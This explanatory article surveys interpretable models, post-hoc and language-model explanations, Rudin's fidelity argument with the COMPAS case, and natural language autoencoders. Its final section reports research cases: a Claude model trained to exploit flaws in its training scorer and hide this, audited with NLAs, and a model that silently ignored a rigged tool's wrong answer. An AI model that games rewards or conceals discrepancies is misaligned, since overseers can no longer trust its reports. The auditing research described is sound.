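# Combining interpretable models with generated natural-language explanations

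## What transparent models and generated explanations are

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. For example, it might take in facts about a loan applicant and return the chance that the applicant will default. A transparent model has a form that lets a person follow how it turns inputs into a prediction. Many researchers call such models "inherently interpretable" or "intrinsically interpretable". An opaque model, or black box, is too complicated for anyone to follow, or its owner keeps its workings secret. A generated explanation is an account of a model, or of a single prediction, that a program writes in ordinary language. Today that program is usually a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

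Transparent models and generated explanations usually appear as alternatives. Someone who can read a model seems to have little need for a written explanation of it, and people most want written explanations of models that nobody can read. Combining the two means either describing a readable model in words or using a language model to help make a readable one.

### Models that a person can read

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen to suit its field, that make it easier for people to understand. For data in tables, where every column means something on its own (age, income, blood pressure), the usual constraint is to keep the model small. A program that builds decision trees, for instance, can search for the tree that minimises

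average error + C × number of leaves,

where C is the amount of accuracy that the builder would give up to have one leaf fewer.

Scoring systems are small enough for a doctor to use without a computer. One that Rudin and colleagues reproduce screens for sleep apnoea. It gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index reaches 40, and minus 6 for being female. A patient who scores above 1 screens positive and may need a proper test. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 28 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which is positive. With normal blood pressure she would score −2. The list of points is the whole model, so anyone can answer a what-if question by recalculating the score.

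A decision tree is a branching set of questions whose answers lead to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a set of if-then statements that the computer tries in order until one fits. Trees and rule lists suit problems with interactions, where a fact matters only when combined with others, such as high blood pressure in a man over 70 who has had a stroke.

The model class that matters most for what follows is the generalised additive model, or GAM:

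f(x) = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fp(xp)

Here x1 to xp are the inputs, b0 is a baseline, and each fj is a curve learned for a single input. A reader can plot every curve, look up a case's value on each, and add the heights. Each height is one input's contribution to the prediction and can be negative. If all the curves are straight lines, the GAM is an ordinary linear model, and if they are a few steps with whole-number heights, it is a scoring system. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from many small decision trees, fitted one after another, often with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs. A concept bottleneck applies the idea to images and text by making the prediction pass through a layer of variables with names people understand.

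Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that a linear model's coefficients are not a good guide to how much each input matters when the inputs are correlated. For example, people with high debts also tend to miss payments, so the procedure that fits a loan-default model may assign the shared effect of debt and missed payments to either input. The reader can still see exactly what the model computes, but that doesn't show what causes people to default.

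### A loan application

Suppose a bank has fitted a GAM to its past loans. Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so the model's sum, f, is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of no default. The formula 1/(1 + e^−f) converts f to a probability. One applicant has a high debt ratio, some missed payments and two years in their current job.

| Term | Contribution | Running total | Chance of default so far |
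|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Debt ratio | +0.9 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Missed payments | +1.2 | +0.1 | 52% |
| Two years in the job | −0.4 | −0.3 | 43% |

The model's estimate is 43%. Changing the order of the contributions would leave their values the same but change the percentages along the way. Missed payments raise the chance from 25% to 52% in this table, but would raise it from 12% to 31% if they came straight after the baseline. So turning a contribution into a phrase like "added so many points" takes some care, even with every number in view.

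### Explanations that come afterwards

An opaque model has no such table, and many researchers try to supply one. A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces after training, and it plays no part in the prediction. Some methods fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque model's outputs, for people to read instead.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method for calculating how much each input contributes to an opaque model's prediction. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, which is the best guess for an applicant about whom nothing is known. It then reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. The order matters when inputs interact. If a model adds 0.6 only when high debt and missed payments occur together,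 whichever is revealed second is credited with the whole 0.6. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each is credited with 0.3, and the contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average.

This way of sharing comes from the Shapley value in game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive division meets three conditions at once: the shares sum to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never shrinks when the model is changed to depend on it more. The guarantee covers the exact values, but computing them requires going through every subset of the inputs, more than a million subsets for 20 inputs. In practice, programs estimate the values, often by assuming that the inputs vary independently, which is false for inputs such as debts and missed payments.

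For the loan GAM, SHAP would take extra steps to produce the same contributions as the table above. A GAM without pair terms has no interactions, so if the inputs are independent and each curve averages zero, the contributions are the same whatever order the inputs are added in. Lundberg and Lee themselves say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and Rudin and colleagues leave SHAP out of their survey because, they say, interpretable models do not need it.

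Contributions in log-odds are not much use to most loan applicants, but generated explanations can put them into words. A program can use the numbers to fill in a fixed template ("The factor that raised the estimate most was ___") or give them to a language model and ask for a readable paragraph. If the predictor is itself a language model, a user can ask it why it answered as it did, and its reply is called a self-explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) lists the usual forms of self-explanation: step-by-step reasoning, a list of the words that mattered, or a change to the input that would have changed the answer.

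A template can report only what goes into its blanks. A language model can write anything, including the following about the applicant above:

- "Missed payments raised the estimate most."
- "The short time in the job raised the estimate."
- "The applicant is careless."

The sentence about missed payments is true, since +1.2 is the largest contribution. The one about the job is false, because two years in the job lowered the estimate by 0.4. Readers could easily believe it, since most people expect a short stay in a job to count against a borrower. Contributions are measured from the baseline, so the sentence is false even though ten years in the job might have lowered the estimate further. The model has no input for character, so it cannot support the remark about carelessness, and the payments may have lapsed because of an illness or a bank's error. That remark is a confabulation, a statement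 that nothing in the model or its input supports.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The missed-payments sentence has both. The job sentence is plausible but unfaithful. The sentence about carelessness is also unfaithful, and it is plausible at least to a loan officer who already thinks that way. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

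They therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation leaves things out, and they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. The missed-payments sentence, for example, is true but omits the debt ratio, which contributed nearly as much.

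A reader can quickly check the sentences about the loan GAM against its table, but an opaque model has no such table. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the faithfulness of explanations for opaque models as an open validation problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. This difference is the main reason to study generated explanations of transparent models. However, Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. They cite attention weights, numbers inside a language model that some researchers treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that use.

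Simulatability is how well someone who has the model or its explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, test it with forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output, which is trivial when the explanation reveals the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case explained and then predict the model's output for an altered version. A reader of the missed-payments sentence would correctly expect the estimate to drop sharply for the same applicant with a better payment record, since it falls from 43% to 18% without that contribution. A reader of the job sentence would expect the estimate to fall if the two years stopped counting, but it would rise to 52%. Someone who had the table could calculate these changes exactly. "The applicant is careless"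 names no input to change, so it gives a reader little basis for a prediction.

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's outputs without being faithful to the model. For example, if applicants with five credit cards usually have missed payments too, the explanation "the model gives lower scores to people with many cards" would help a reader guess the outputs, even though the number of cards is not an input to the model.

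Better prose does not necessarily make a model easier to predict either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open language models answer 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage of text. A stronger model then tried to predict the answer to one question after seeing the answer to the other, with or without an explanation. A fixed template that quoted the sentence with the most influence on the answer raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the same evidence as a single fluent sentence, the gain shrank to about 2 points. The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped most, with gains of 18 to 24 points. But Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points, compared with 24 for its own, so most of what the predictor learned was probably about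 the passage. The figures also do not carry over directly to people, because the predictor was a language model, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation.

### MYCIN and the explanation of rules

Some programs in the 1970s could already describe readable models in English. One was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, so its knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the team took from medical specialists, and none of it was learned from data.

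MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe had added a command that printed the current rule in Lisp, a programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, the team saw that printing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis, another member, turned this into two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a doctor types WHY when asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, lists what it has established so far (the stain, the shape, the response to oxygen) and prints the rest of rule 37, which states that if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence",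 with a weight of 0.8, for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the broader goal that this step serves. HOW works in the other direction, showing where a fact came from. For the response to oxygen, MYCIN cites rule 27. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

The program produced these answers with simple methods. The team composed every rule from a library of about 60 building blocks, each with a fill-in-the-blank English template, so new rules made from these blocks needed no new descriptions. During a consultation, the program also kept a history tree, which recorded each goal, the rules it tried and the clause at which a rule failed. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. To interpret doctors' free-form questions, it needed only a dictionary of some 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns, because the subject was so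 narrow. The program generated its explanations from the rules it had run and the record of running them, so an answer could be clumsy or irrelevant but, barring a bug, could not contain a reason that the program had not used.

MYCIN's answers were faithful, but people still found them inadequate. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to teach medical students with the rules and found that the program could not explain why any of them was right. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight but omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could not explain its strategy either, because some of the strategy was implicit in the order of the clauses, and the program tried the rules simply in the order the team had entered them. Mueller and colleagues (2019) report in *Explanation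 in Human-AI Systems* that by the late 1980s researchers had come to call it a myth that a recap of a program's steps amounts to an explanation. The loan GAM has the same gap. "Missed payments raised the estimate most" is an accurate recap, but an applicant may well ask why missed payments should matter so much.

Learned models then replaced hand-written rules, and the opaque ones could not be explained even by a recap of their steps. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) contrasts expert systems, which were explainable through their rules, with later models that are largely uninterpretable. A neural network can log every step of its arithmetic, but the steps are multiplications of unnamed numbers, so a template has nothing to translate. Nobody wrote the learned weights, so nobody can be asked to justify them, although this loss is easy to exaggerate, since Clancey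 found that doctors often could not justify the rules they followed. Templates still work when the learned model is itself a tree or a set of rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, describes a tool called ExpliClas that writes text from the rules a learned tree applied to a case.

Unlike MYCIN's templates, language models can answer follow-up questions, adjust their answers to the reader and explain why tetracycline is bad for children. They can also give a reason that played no part in the prediction, which the templates could not do.

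Researchers disagree about what to do with this ability. Cynthia Rudin and others argue that a transparent model is enough on its own and should replace the opaque one when the stakes are high. Others keep the opaque model and explain it in words. Between these positions are three ways to combine a transparent model with a language model. The language model can describe an existing transparent model, as MYCIN's templates described its rules. It can help build a transparent model by suggesting inputs or writing rules, and the resulting model then makes the predictions. Or engineers can build named concepts into the language model itself, so that its predictions must pass through variables a person can read.

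## The case for models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that can seriously harm someone if a transparent model would predict as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she applies this to bail, lending and medicine, and argues that adding a separate explanation does not make the opaque model acceptable. In an interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she does accept opaque models for advertising, and for outlining organs in medical scans, where a person can correct the result.

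### The fidelity argument

Rudin's main argument is about faithfulness, which she also calls fidelity. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model, meant to reproduce what an opaque model does in a form that people can read.
2. If the explanation were perfectly faithful, it would equal the original model, and people could make their predictions with the explanation alone.
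3. In that case the original had a readable form all along, so it was never opaque.
4. Therefore any readable explanation of a truly opaque model is wrong somewhere.

Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the opaque model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and someone looking at a single case cannot tell which group it belongs to. She concludes that this person can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Critics of opaque models still use this argument. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, quotes a version by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who argues that a system whose explanations are always right is not a black box, and that nobody can trust explanations that are sometimes wrong.

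The argument is stronger than the practical lesson drawn from it. If a surrogate fails only for a known group, such as applicants with no credit history, a bank could still rely on it for everyone else. A wrong explanation also doesn't make the prediction wrong, although it removes one way to check the prediction.

Rudin has other objections, which apply even when a surrogate's outputs match the model's almost perfectly. One is that the surrogate can reach the same predictions from different inputs, as with the credit cards and missed payments above. Her example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal record but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are Black". That rule would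 badly mislead a judge or defendant about what the model had done. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

An explanation can also leave out how a model uses the evidence. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. They show which pixels mattered, but not why those pixels suggest a dog. A separate explanation model also gives developers a second model to troubleshoot when the system makes a mistake.

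### COMPAS and a three-rule list

Rudin's main case study is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Courts across the United States use it in decisions about bail and parole. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), collects answers to 137 questions and keeps the calculation secret.

Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica investigated the tool in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants. The model used each defendant's race, age, sex, number of prior offences, current charge and whether they later reoffended to predict whether they would get a medium or high score. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even though race is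 not one of the tool's 137 questions.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out what COMPAS computes. According to its documentation, only a defendant's age and age at first arrest can lower the score. People with no record before the current arrest should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age, so the lowest points on a plot of score against age should show the effect of age alone. Northpointe's guide gives a formula in which that effect is a straight line, but the lowest points follow a line that bends and becomes less steep with age. The general score falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from then until 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

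Rudin and her co-authors subtracted this curve from the COMPAS score and tried to predict what was left. Including race barely improved the predictions. Their best method had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They suggest that, after accounting for age and criminal record, COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, but acknowledge that only the company could confirm this.

Their criticism of ProPublica is partly mistaken. They say that its model assumed a linear effect of age, but ProPublica's published results put age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Three bands can still miss part of a nonlinear effect, and because Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, the race term could have captured some of the age effect that the bands missed. ProPublica also presented its model as a test for disparity, and its other main finding does not depend on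 that model. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants.

COMPAS is an odd example for the fidelity argument, because Rudin suspects that its formula would be readable if Northpointe, the company behind it, published it. The case is better evidence against secrecy, because outsiders had an official description and a model built by journalists but could not check either against the real calculation. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that Northpointe later replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description.

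Secrecy can hurt defendants directly. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score. Rudin argues that long forms make such errors common, because if 1% of entries are wrong and a form has over 130 of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. The company, equivant, disputes the count. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 questions measure defendants' needs. Rudin and her co-authors have since accepted that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the questions. At the same 1% error rate, about 23% of defendants would have a mistake in those 26 answers, compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs.

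Three inputs are enough for a transparent model that predicts about as well. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the best possible rule list. From the Broward County data it produced this one:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
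2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each rule, much like the decision-tree formula above. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best result that any completion of each unfinished list could achieve. If that result is worse than the best complete list so far, the program discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. Once it has examined or discarded every list, the best remaining one is provably optimal. The proof applies only to the training data and to lists made from the conditions the program started with.

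In tests on defendants whose data the program had not used, its lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test sets. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no new charge" for every defendant in ProPublica's data would be right about 55% of the time. The comparison also turns COMPAS's ten-point score into a yes or no, which loses some of its detail.

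The rule lists have much the same racial gap in error rates as COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues think this may come from differences in age and criminal record, since Black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior offences on average. But because the lists are transparent, people can challenge specific rules. For example, a defence lawyer could object that the list predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has no prior offences. Rudin and her co-authors value the list because people can see what it computes and criticise it, but they do not recommend using it in court.

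### Why an accurate simple model may exist

One success could be luck, so Rudin also gives a general reason to expect simple models to do well. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film. The Rashomon set is the set of all models f for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε,

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts and ε is how much worse than the best a model may be. If the best model is right 66.5% of the time and ε is one percentage point, every model that is right at least 65.5% of the time is in the set.

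Rudin argues that if this set is large and diverse, some of its members are probably close to a simple function, so the set probably contains a simple model too. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that simpler models exist in the set under certain assumptions, but not for every dataset. The set's size is hard to measure directly, so Rudin and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb in their 2021 survey that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

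Rudin's more recent work also considers noise in the outcomes being predicted. Two people with identical records may behave differently after release, so no model can predict perfectly. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of one of her talks, explains that noisy outcomes make it harder to measure which model is better and make complex models generalise poorly. More of the good models are then simple. This argument fits loans, health care and crime, where luck and unrecorded facts affect the outcome. It gives much less reason to expect that a simple model can recognise a dog in a clear photograph, where the right answer is hardly in doubt.

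Rudin's own projects support the argument when the data is tabular. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Her team instead entered an additive model, which predicted as well as the opaque ones and won a prize. In her work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the bigger gains came after people could read the models and spot errors in the data. She chose these cases herself, and wider comparisons of accuracy come later.

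She therefore wants the burden of proof to change. Her stronger proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate transparent model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of transparent alternatives.

The Rashomon effect also causes a problem for transparent models. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on ten overlapping parts of the Broward County data. For a 24-year-old with two prior offences, seven of the resulting rule lists predict no new charge and three predict one. Each list accurately shows how it reaches its own prediction, but not that an equally good list predicts the opposite. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but the defendant may disagree.

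### Explanations that are true but incomplete

The fidelity argument rules out a perfect readable copy of an opaque model. Individual statements about the model can still be true, just as the missed-payments sentence about the loan GAM is true but incomplete. For example, anyone who can run the opaque model twice can check the claim that removing the missed payments would lower one applicant's estimate.

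Rudin now accepts something similar for rule-based models. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) write that a faithful explanation need not be complete. They want lenders to explain refusals without revealing enough for a competitor to copy the model. By "transparent" they mean open to outsiders, so their models are readable but secret. Suppose the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. Under their definition, a lender may tell a 20-year-old applicant that the reason was "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". They defend this by pointing out that the lender could split the rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for people over 20, without changing any decision.

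That definition seems too loose. The applicant would reasonably expect a better result at 21 and would not get one, so the explanation fails the counterfactual simulation test. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that other reasons may exist, but the notice would not correct the impression that age mattered.

They still call post-hoc explanations of opaque models unfaithful. Rudin makes a weaker claim in an SPIE interview, *Beyond the black box*, where she says such explanations are generally unfaithful or else "so incomplete that they become useless anyway". The second part of her claim is about usefulness, so the fidelity argument cannot settle it. Her objection to counterfactual explanations is also about usefulness. "You would have qualified with $5,000 less debt" may be true, but a different change, such as getting a better-paid job, might be easier for that applicant, and the lender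 has no way of knowing which is easier.

The earlier point about checking still holds. People can test what an opaque model does in particular cases, but it is much harder to confirm a claim about why it does so.

### Large models and untrained readers

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton objects that no type of model is readable at every size. A linear model with thousands of terms or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Rudin largely agrees. She cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, and complains that older tree-building programs may use 200 conditions where five would do. She is therefore arguing for small models, or for large ones that give a short reason in each case.

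Some large models make individual decisions that are easy to follow. Rudin describes a lender with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. A rejected applicant needs to see only the rule that applied. Similarly, a decision tree with 20 levels can have over a million leaves, but each applicant's path has at most 20 questions.

Every term in a generalized additive model (GAM) counts in every prediction. Suppose a GAM has 300 terms, and for one applicant five of them contribute +0.4 each and the other 295 contribute +0.01 each. The top five add up to 2.0 and the rest to 2.95, so a list of the "main reasons" would leave out more than half of the total. Reading all 300 terms is impractical, so any usable explanation of this model is partial, even though the whole model is open to inspection.

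Small models also leave some details unexplained. The three-rule list refers to prior offences without specifying whether they are arrests, charges or convictions. This distinction can affect results. When Rudin and her co-authors reconstructed COMPAS, they first counted charges, then switched to arrests after Northpointe told them which it used, and got a clearer result. The list also gives no reason for treating 23-year-olds differently from 24-year-olds. Angelino and colleagues warn that its rules are not causal and do not account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

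Readers can also miss what a model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A transparent model would let them see the omission, but only if they thought to check for it. A sentence such as "this score takes no account of the current charge" would tell them directly. Rudin's argument gives no reason to object to that sentence, because it describes the model without replacing it. Whether such sentences help people in practice is a question for the experiments discussed later.

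Rudin's alternative is hardest to apply to models that work with free text. Rudin and Carlson (2019) wrote in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even among deep neural networks. By 2026 Rudin was making an exception for language models. She told AIhub that researchers have no idea how to make them interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. In an interview with Gulan (2026), she compared them to a smoothie, where it is impossible to tell where any ingredient went. For now, people who want to know why a language model gave a particular answer have no transparent equivalent to use instead.

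## The case for explaining opaque models in words

Rudin's exception for language models covers much of what people now do with machine learning. A general language model can summarise a contract, find a bug in a program or answer a question that its developers never anticipated. No scoring system or GAM can do these tasks, because they need a fixed set of meaningful inputs and a single outcome to predict. Rudin asks whether a transparent model would do as well, but for these tasks there is no transparent model to compare. People must use an opaque model or do the work themselves. If they use the model, the question is whether a written account of its reasons is better than no account.

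This argument from capability applies only to tasks that need a general model. A bank that estimates defaults from a table of debts and payments can use the loan GAM, because the task doesn't require a language model's other abilities, such as translation.

Words also have advantages over charts. A plot can show a GAM's curve and a coloured grid can show a pair term, but neither can show a pattern across dozens of inputs. For the 300-term GAM described earlier, a bar chart of the main reasons would leave out the small contributions that make up most of the total. The sentence "many small effects together outweighed the five largest" includes them, although it doesn't identify them. The patterns inside a language model are larger still. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a method described below, points out that earlier tools for inspecting these models produce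 complex outputs that only trained researchers can interpret.

Readers can also ask follow-up questions. An applicant who learns that missed payments raised the estimate may want to know whether those from ten years ago count. A chart shows this only if its designer anticipated the question, and MYCIN could answer only from its rules and its record of the session. A language model can respond to almost any question, but each response is a new generated explanation and may be wrong even if the first was right.

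### Three ways to produce the words

One way to explain an opaque model in words is to have a language model turn SHAP's list of each input's contribution into a paragraph. This suits opaque models that work on tables, such as large collections of decision trees. The paragraph inherits any errors in the SHAP estimates, including those caused by correlated inputs, and the language model can add more. SHAP is less helpful for explaining a language model, whose input may be thousands of words that mean little individually.

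A user can get a self-explanation just by asking the model for one. However, ordinary training teaches a language model to write answers that suit the question, and does not check the model's explanations of itself against what it computed.

The third way is to have a separate program read the numbers inside the model and describe them. Anthropic published such a method in May 2026, and other researchers have since tested it closely.

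### Natural language autoencoders

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the model updates in turn. An activation is the list for one token after one layer. It holds information the model has extracted from the text so far, but its numbers have no labels for what they represent.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate an activation into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, called the target model, and works as follows:

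1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h for one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with h inserted where one of the tokens would be. It writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, without the original text, and outputs AR(z), its estimate of h.
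4. Training adjusts both copies to bring AR(z) closer to h.

The objective is to minimise the reconstruction error,

average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers after scaling h to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of word choices and the error can't be traced back through them smoothly. In the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

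Training fails if both copies start unmodified, because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and so writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off texts at random points and ask another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the features that a model would be "thinking about" at each point. They then train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, since the verbaliser first learns to describe activations by imitating another model's guesses about them.

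The objective doesn't require the explanation to be readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, training also applies a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In outline, the verbaliser's reward is

−‖h − AR(z)‖² − β × KL(current verbaliser, verbaliser after the warm start),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The verbaliser loses reward as its choice of words drifts from the style of the summaries.

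The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

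The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Rudin complains that an explanation gives developers a second model to troubleshoot, and an NLA adds two opaque models.

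### What the explanations helped people find

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where an explanation led researchers to something they could confirm without it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA explanations referred to Russian even before the user's message mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected the cause was faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

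In a second case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then reused that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature affects an output, supported this account.

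Researchers can also edit an explanation and observe the effect on the target model. In one example, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit details to mouse details, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Claude's activation. The new line then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The explanation therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme, but not precisely enough to control it reliably.

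In the hardest test, an AI agent had to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and discover its hidden motive without seeing its training data. The researchers had trained the model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for inspecting the model. The NLA therefore improved the agent's results, although most audits still failed.

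*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether verbalisers only paraphrase the text that the target model has just read, using twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Across these models, the explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. This is evidence against plain copying, although a good guesser might also work out the word from the hints. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models, before those models learned a secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly found that NLAs lose little explained variance on lightly modified copies of a model, so auditors may not need to train a new NLA for each copy.

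### Confabulation and a partial remedy

NLA explanations often contain false details. The explanation of the rabbit couplet, for example, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme of a text were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so they expected further training to reduce confabulation, but it stayed roughly flat.

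In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues trained NLAs for three small open models with Anthropic's recipe and found that the explanations became less reliable as the reconstructions improved. Anthropic found no such decline, possibly because it used different models and graders.

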